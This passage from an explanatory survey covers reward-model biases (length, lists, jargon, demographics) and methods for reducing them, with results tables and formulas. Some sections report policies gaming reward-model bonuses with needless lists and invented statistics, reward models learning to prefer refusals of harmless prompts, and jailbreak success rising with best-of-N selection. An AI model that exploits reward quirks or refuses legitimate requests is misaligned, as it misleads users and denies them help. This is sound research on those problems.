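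*Patterning in Practice* describes a similar unintended effect in a reward model and identifies much of its cause. Patterning gives each existing preference pair a weight and trains a new reward model on the weighted data, without adding edited answers.

To find the weights, the researchers first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from Skywork. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fit a certain training pair well also do well on the Hard split of *RM-Bench*, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. The estimated effect of pair $j$ on split $s$ is

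$$\chi_{s,j} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\,[\,\phi_s,\ \ell_j - L\,]$$

where $\phi_s$ is a copy's loss on the split, $\ell_j$ its loss on the pair, and $L$ its average loss on the training data. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split.

Next, the researchers chose how they wanted the losses to change. Their target $d\mu$ was $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, so they were asking for a higher loss on Easy. The weights are

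$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which finds the smallest overall adjustment with the desired effect. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. The bottom three rows cover 157 prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" For each prompt, the wrong answer is a refusal.

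| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| All prompts, patterning | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Harmless safety prompts, ordinary training | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Harmless safety prompts, patterning | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |
| Harmless safety prompts, patterning with 2,112 weights reset | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.8 |

Across all prompts, the score on the Hard split rose by 14.2 points. The score on the Easy split fell by a similar amount, which was part of the goal, because style indicates the correct answer on that split.

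An unintended effect was that easy accuracy on harmless safety prompts fell by 44.1 points, to little better than guessing. Normal accuracy fell too, by 16.8 points. Both answers have the same style on that split, so losing style as a helpful clue can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers suspected that the new weights penalised long answers too broadly. Helpful answers are usually much longer than refusals, so they searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was not. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. For the 2,112 in which the chosen answer was also more than twice as long as the refusal, the average was 0.27. More than a quarter of those had negative weights, which trained the new model to prefer the refusal.

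Length accounted for only about 60% of this reduction, since other pairs with equally lopsided lengths but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

To test the explanation, the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on these prompts then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and overall Hard accuracy rose by 14.6 points, slightly more than before. So most of the loss in Easy accuracy was avoidable and did nothing to reduce the bias.

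They also tried a finer target, with separate goals for five kinds of prompt. This nearly eliminated the problem, and Easy accuracy on harmless safety prompts fell by only 1.7 points. But the overall gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Protecting the prompts named in the target may have shifted some of the accuracy loss to prompts outside it.

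Weighting pairs by length alone did much worse. In a single run, accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard, which reversed the bias, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points.

### Treating several biases at once

If bias can move from one feature to a related one, treating both together should help, as the list ties did in the first example. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on a mixture of length, jargon and vagueness edits provide a partial test. The table shows the percentage-point drop in disagreement with people.

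| Bias | Trained on this bias alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Jargon | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| Vagueness | 22.7 | 17.9 |

The reported results show no sign that reducing one of the three biases in the mixture increased another. But the mixture left out structure and sycophancy, and the results don't cover them, so they can't show whether the models began to rely more on lists or flattery.

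The small rises in disagreement on structure and sycophancy after single-bias training aren't evidence that reducing one bias increases another either, because they occurred in models trained to reduce those same biases.

### A test matrix

To find out whether reducing one bias has increased another, a trainer needs to test every treated model for every bias, including those the treatment didn't target. Chand and colleagues arranged their results in a grid of treated models and biases. A version for reward models, with invented numbers, might look like this. The bias columns show the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model and people prefer an answer with the feature.

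| Extra training data | Length bias | List bias | Jargon bias | Accuracy when styles match | Accuracy on harmless safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 26 | 3 | 27 | 75% | 92% |
| Length edits | 8 | 15 | 26 | 75% | 78% |
| Jargon edits | 25 | 4 | 9 | 70% | 87% |
| Length and list edits | 9 | 4 | 27 | 74% | 90% |

The row for ordinary pairs is the baseline, because any further training can change a model. Compared with that baseline, training on length edits reduced length bias by 18 points but raised list bias by 12, so some of the bias shifted from length to lists. It also lowered accuracy on the safety prompts, while accuracy elsewhere stayed the same. Adding list edits largely fixed both problems.

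With the jargon edits, accuracy fell by 5 points on both kinds of prompt, but no other bias grew by more than a point. Accuracy has to be measured on pairs with matching styles, because any model that stops using length will do worse on pairs where the longer answer happens to be right.

A real matrix would need more columns, including ones for combinations of groups, such as black women, and one for the writing style of the language model that made the edits. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

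With so many cells, some will change by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 test pairs for each bias, so they could easily have missed a 5-point rise. About 770 pairs per bias would reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

Testing the same pairs before and after treatment makes better use of the data. The tester counts how many preferences flipped in each direction, as Paraschou and colleagues did with correct and incorrect answers. If 8 out of 100 pairs flip towards the answer with a list and 2 flip away from it, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.11). If the proportions are the same with 500 pairs (40 flips against 10), the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

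Results can vary widely between training runs, and adding test pairs doesn't reduce that variation. After patterning, Easy accuracy on the harmless safety prompts had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the five runs, compared with 1.1 after ordinary training. A trainer who ran each method only once could badly misjudge the damage.

The matrix can also guide the next round of edits. Alavi's procedure finds the edit that changes the model's outputs most, adds it to the training data, and repeats until no edit changes the outputs more than edits known to be irrelevant. For reward models, it would be safer to choose the feature on which the model's preferences differ most from people's, because a feature such as length should sometimes affect the score.

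## Does a debiased reward model produce a less biased policy?

A matrix like this describes the reward model, but users only see the policy's answers. Fairness researchers faced a similar gap between a pretrained language model and the systems that others fine-tune from it. They hoped that debiasing the pretrained model once would make all of those systems fairer.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks. One is to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other is to decide whether a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page is toxic. The researchers altered the pretrained model in several ways, fine-tuned each version, and compared its bias before and after fine-tuning.

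One alteration was a projection method that, like hard debiasing, removes a bias direction from the embeddings. It weakened the pretrained model's associations between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often if their biographies had originally used "he" rather than "she". Steed and colleagues also replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, erasing any stereotypes the model had learned. After fine-tuning, the bias followed nearly the same pattern across occupations as in the normal model (a correlation of 0.93). On the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64. The typical bias shrank a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not.

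The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A reduction in the pretrained association as large as the one debiasing had produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Even so, balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, which doesn't change how they describe women and men, barely changed the bias of the pretrained classifiers.

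CDA during pretraining had also failed to help with biographies in the study by Webster and colleagues. By contrast, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that bias treatment during an earlier round of fine-tuning could still reduce bias after a second round without treatment.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

When a classifier is fine-tuned, thousands of new labels can overwrite what it inherited from the pretrained model. In RLHF, the policy gets only the reward model's scores, so debiasing the reward model should matter more than debiasing a pretrained model. However, any bias that remains in the reward model is part of what the policy learns to maximise.

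The RLHF objective from the first section has a known solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a feature adds exactly $b$ points to any answer's score, the odds that an answer has the feature rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. DPO uses this relationship in reverse.

Suppose the reference model puts a needless list in 10% of its answers. The reward model originally gives lists 0.64 points, and CDA cuts this to 0.10. The table shows how often the best possible policy would use a needless list.

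| Price of moving away from the reference ($\beta$) | Bonus of 0.64 | Bonus of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 23% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 45% |

CDA removed 84% of the bonus, but with a low $\beta$ the policy still uses needless lists more than four times as often as before. Real training usually does not reach the best possible policy, so these figures are upper limits.

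Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect when answers are otherwise equal, because any bonus, however small, decides the choice. If 10% of answers contain a list, the system returns one with a list 57% of the time when picking from 8 answers and 99.9% of the time when picking from 64.

### Shorter answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the benefits of RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts, carried over to policies. Starting with Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter open model, they used each reward model for best-of-N sampling and to choose the best and worst of five answers as training pairs for DPO. They then used the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark to measure how often the resulting answers beat GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often they would win if both models' answers were equally long.

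| Method | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN (removes length only) | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
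| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Policies trained with RRM gave answers that were 29% to 42% shorter and still won slightly more often. Most of the headline improvement comes from correcting the win rate for length. For DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the uncorrected win rate by only about 2.

The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate for DPO was 51.7%, less than a percentage point lower. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, the policy did slightly better without ties (8.44 against 8.31). Most of the improvement seems to have come from the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats a borrowed one.

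Sampling more candidates didn't make the length bias worse here, since the answers the ordinary reward model chose at N = 64 were not longer than those it chose at N = 8. The test with the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:" also used best-of-N sampling, with the phrase added at random to between 5% and 50% of the candidate answers. RRM chose answers containing the phrase at rates closer to these than the ordinary model did.

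Kim and colleagues, who edit length and content separately, trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results below are averages of three runs against Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
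| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| CDA, first version | 30.7% | 36.1% | 1,072 |
| CDA, second version | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The two CDA versions started from different models. The main results and the appendix are inconsistent about which version started from which model, but the two versions' scores are too close for this to matter.

The original reward model strongly favoured long answers, yet its policy wrote answers no longer than before. Training with the CDA reward models cut answer length almost in half. A reward model indifferent to length would give a policy no direct reason to shorten its answers. The CDA models may now favour short answers, or the policy may have learned to express good content more briefly, but the win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

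The advantage also shrinks in comparisons that use newer models. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2, the length-controlled win rate was 12.5% for both CDA policies and 7.1% for the policy trained with the original reward model. Without length control, the win rates differed by about 1 point. Kim and colleagues call the newer models judges, but win rates this low make more sense if those models were the opponents.

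### Choosing from more answers

Srivastava and colleagues used Crome, which edits relevant features, for best-of-N sampling but didn't train a policy with it. Gemma-2-9B-it generated N answers to each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared Crome's choice with an ordinary reward model's.

| N | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Tie | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
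| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's win rate and its competitor's both grow with N, probably because two reward models are less likely to pick the same answer when they have more to choose from. At each N, Crome wins about two thirds of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The results against RRM were almost identical.

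A safety test on WildGuardTest shows what stronger selection can do. WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless prompts, including attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts for which the attack succeeded.

| N | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

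Srivastava and colleagues present this as a success for Crome, and Crome was the safest of the three at every N. But choosing from more answers made all three less safe, though successful attacks rose by 7.2 points with Crome rather than 9.4. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from about 7.5% to about 6%. All three reward models apparently favour answers that comply, and a compliant answer is more likely to be available when there are more to choose from.

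### The same answer under two prompts

The most detailed evidence on demographic bias in policies comes from an October 2026 study by Demir and colleagues. They changed how training uses the reward model's scores, but not the reward model itself.

The dataset contains 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or a man. The prompts came from public collections of health questions, general requests and questions about public figures. One language model wrote the pairs, and another labelled them under a policy developed with subject experts.

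| Label | Number of pairs | What a good policy should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either | Advice before a blind date |

A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the group changes a medical risk or the answer must list different people. The labeller had to name the content that should differ. The boundaries are debatable. Gift recommendations are labelled agnostic, but a request for Disneyland rides that a "male ten year old" would enjoy is labelled invariant. A parent who mentions the child's sex may want the answer to use it. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels involve contestable value judgements.

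They then tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, on the invariant pairs. A small policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. To keep the text identical, they used only answers with none of the race or gender words on their list. On average, the same answer scored 0.243 points higher under the white prompt than the black one, and 0.236 points higher under the male prompt than the female one.

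The average combines two effects. Answers written for the white prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the black prompt, but answers written for the black prompt scored only 0.153 points higher under the white prompt. So the white prompt adds a constant bonus of about 0.24, and an answer gains about 0.09 more when it appears under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this own-prompt bonus was about 0.15.

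Here are four scores that fit the averages for race. The overall level is invented, and the two answers are equally good on average.

| | Answer written for the white user | Answer written for the black user |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the white prompt | 2.331 | 2.242 |
| Score under the black prompt | 2.000 | 2.089 |

### What GRPO cancels

Demir and colleagues trained their policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, here 16, and GRPO converts their scores to

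$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation. Answers with a positive $z$ become more likely, and those with a negative $z$ less likely.

Both answers in the top row of the table get the constant bonus of 0.242, so it raises $\bar{r}$ by the same amount and cancels out, but the own-prompt bonus remains. If each row were a complete group, the answer written for the white user would get a $z$ of +1 under the white prompt and −1 under the black prompt. In a real group, the answers also differ in quality, so the bonus has a much smaller effect on $z$, but it always rewards writing differently for the two users.

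Only the smaller of the two biases is therefore harmful in GRPO. The larger one, a constant bonus for answers to white and male prompts, could still matter elsewhere. For instance, if a trainer kept only the answers that scored above a fixed threshold, more answers to those prompts would pass.

### Four remedies

Each remedy makes training compare the two prompts in a pair, which ordinary GRPO never does. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the prompts, and $y$ and $y'$ the policy's answers to them.

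Response Matching compares the policy's word choices. At each point in an answer, it works out the probabilities of the next token under both prompts, $q_t$ and $q'_t$, and adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\text{loss} = \text{GRPO loss} + 0.1 \times \text{average of } D_{\mathrm{JS}}(q_t, q'_t)$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

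The other three remedies compare scores. Reward Symmetrization gives each answer the average of its scores under the two prompts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ swaps the race or gender words in the answer to suit the other prompt. It uses a dictionary with rules, much like the one in the first CDA studies, and leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. In the table of four scores, the own-prompt bonus cancels and both answers average 2.166. But averaging doesn't penalise unequal scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both.

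Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap between the average scores for the two prompts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)], \quad \mu' = \mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]$$

This changes the reward for each answer. When the white prompt has the higher average, its better answers lose a little reward and the better answers to the black prompt gain some. But scores under different prompts don't share a scale, which is a weakness of this approach. Even if the policy wrote identical answers for both users, the constant bonus would leave a gap of 0.24, and training would push down the quality of the white user's answers to close it.

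The last remedy, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt, and then again under the other:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

The constant bonus now cancels. In the table, each bracket equals 0.089, the own-prompt bonus, which is what the remedy should reduce.

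### What the policies wrote

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person. This starting policy treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the invariant pairs, with ordinary GRPO or one of the remedies.

The reward model scored all five policies similarly on new prompts that don't mention people. Demographic differences grew the most with ordinary GRPO. That policy finished with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language models also graded the policies' free-text answers for equal substance, equal assumptions about the user's ability, equal tone, and the absence of uncalled-for remarks about race or gender. The ordinary GRPO policy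 ranked last on all four criteria.

Every remedy slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the best grades for free text, but the gap between groups still grew to several times its starting size. When answers written for the two groups were placed under the same prompt, the reward model scored one group's answers 0.41 to 0.97 points higher. The equivalent averages in the starting policy were about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, though these leave out answers that contain race or gender words. Doubling the strength of the remedy reduced the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered the reward and the grades for free text.

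Response Matching did well on forced-choice tests but much worse in free text. A white user who asked its policy how to reach a long-term savings goal got general advice and a statement that race was irrelevant. A Black user got recommendations for Black-led financial institutions and an implausible claim that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster.

A forced-choice test needs only one token, while a long answer gives the policy hundreds of chances to diverge. If the policy has a 0.5% chance of adding a phrase about race at each token, it has a 78% chance of adding at least one within 300 tokens, and each phrase makes others more likely. For the two savings answers, the difference in next-token predictions, which training penalises, was only 0.005, but the finished texts differed by 0.275 on a similar scale.

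Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the policy trained with it added paragraphs of unsolicited commentary. When asked to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, it gave a man a plain comparison but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates and are more likely to face financial hardship. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not discourage it.

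The problem did not show up on BBQ, the multiple-choice test about pairs of people, where even the policy trained with ordinary GRPO scored as more accurate and less biased than the starting policy.

A high reward doesn't guarantee a good answer either. The policies trained with Response Matching and Reward Symmetrization both recommended Test Track to visitors to Disneyland, although the ride is at a different Disney park in Florida. Many of the printed answers also quote suspiciously precise statistics. The policies may have learned that the reward model scores such details highly, so their similar rewards are weak evidence that the remedies preserved quality.

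### Training on both kinds of prompt

A policy trained only on invariant pairs might learn to ignore race and gender altogether. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that added dependent pairs and prompts without people. They applied a remedy only to the invariant pairs and used ordinary rewards for the rest.

On dependent prompts, ordinary GRPO lowered the quality of free-text answers, while both remedies kept it near its original level. The remedies also produced better answers on agnostic pairs, which were not in the training data. But the DiscrimEval gap was as large as with ordinary GRPO. The policy trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching also answered fewer questions correctly when the groups should be treated differently, a sign of mild overcorrection.

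### One policy and one reward model

These results come from one 4-billion-parameter policy trained against one reward model, with two races and two genders stated explicitly in the prompt. Another reward model's own-prompt bonus might be larger or smaller, or might favour different content. A larger policy might be better at finding such a bonus, or might be less biased to begin with. The starting policy was also unusual. An ordinary chat model has already been trained on conversations about people, so it would probably treat the groups differently before this training began.

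The grades for free text are noisy too. Agreement among the three judges, corrected for chance, was only fair (an average weighted kappa of 0.26 on invariant pairs, where 1 is perfect). Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how the policy would have answered the other user. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, but not any bias the judges share.

The style results also come from few models. Liu and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues both used Gemma-2-9B-it to write the answers, and Kim and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model that was already dated. The results from Liu and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues suggest that a reward model with less length bias can lead to shorter answers that language models judge to be no worse. Srivastava and colleagues didn't report how long Crome's chosen answers were. None of the three studies shows how much length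 bias remains in the policy after much longer training.

The closest thing to a direct test for demographic bias comes from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, whose penalty halved the average effect of age, gender and race on policies' decisions. But that test used yes-or-no questions, and Response Matching shows that a policy can do well on those and still give a black user and a white user different advice about saving money. None of these studies has removed a reward model's demographic bias with counterfactual pairs, trained a policy with that reward model, and compared what the policy writes to different groups.
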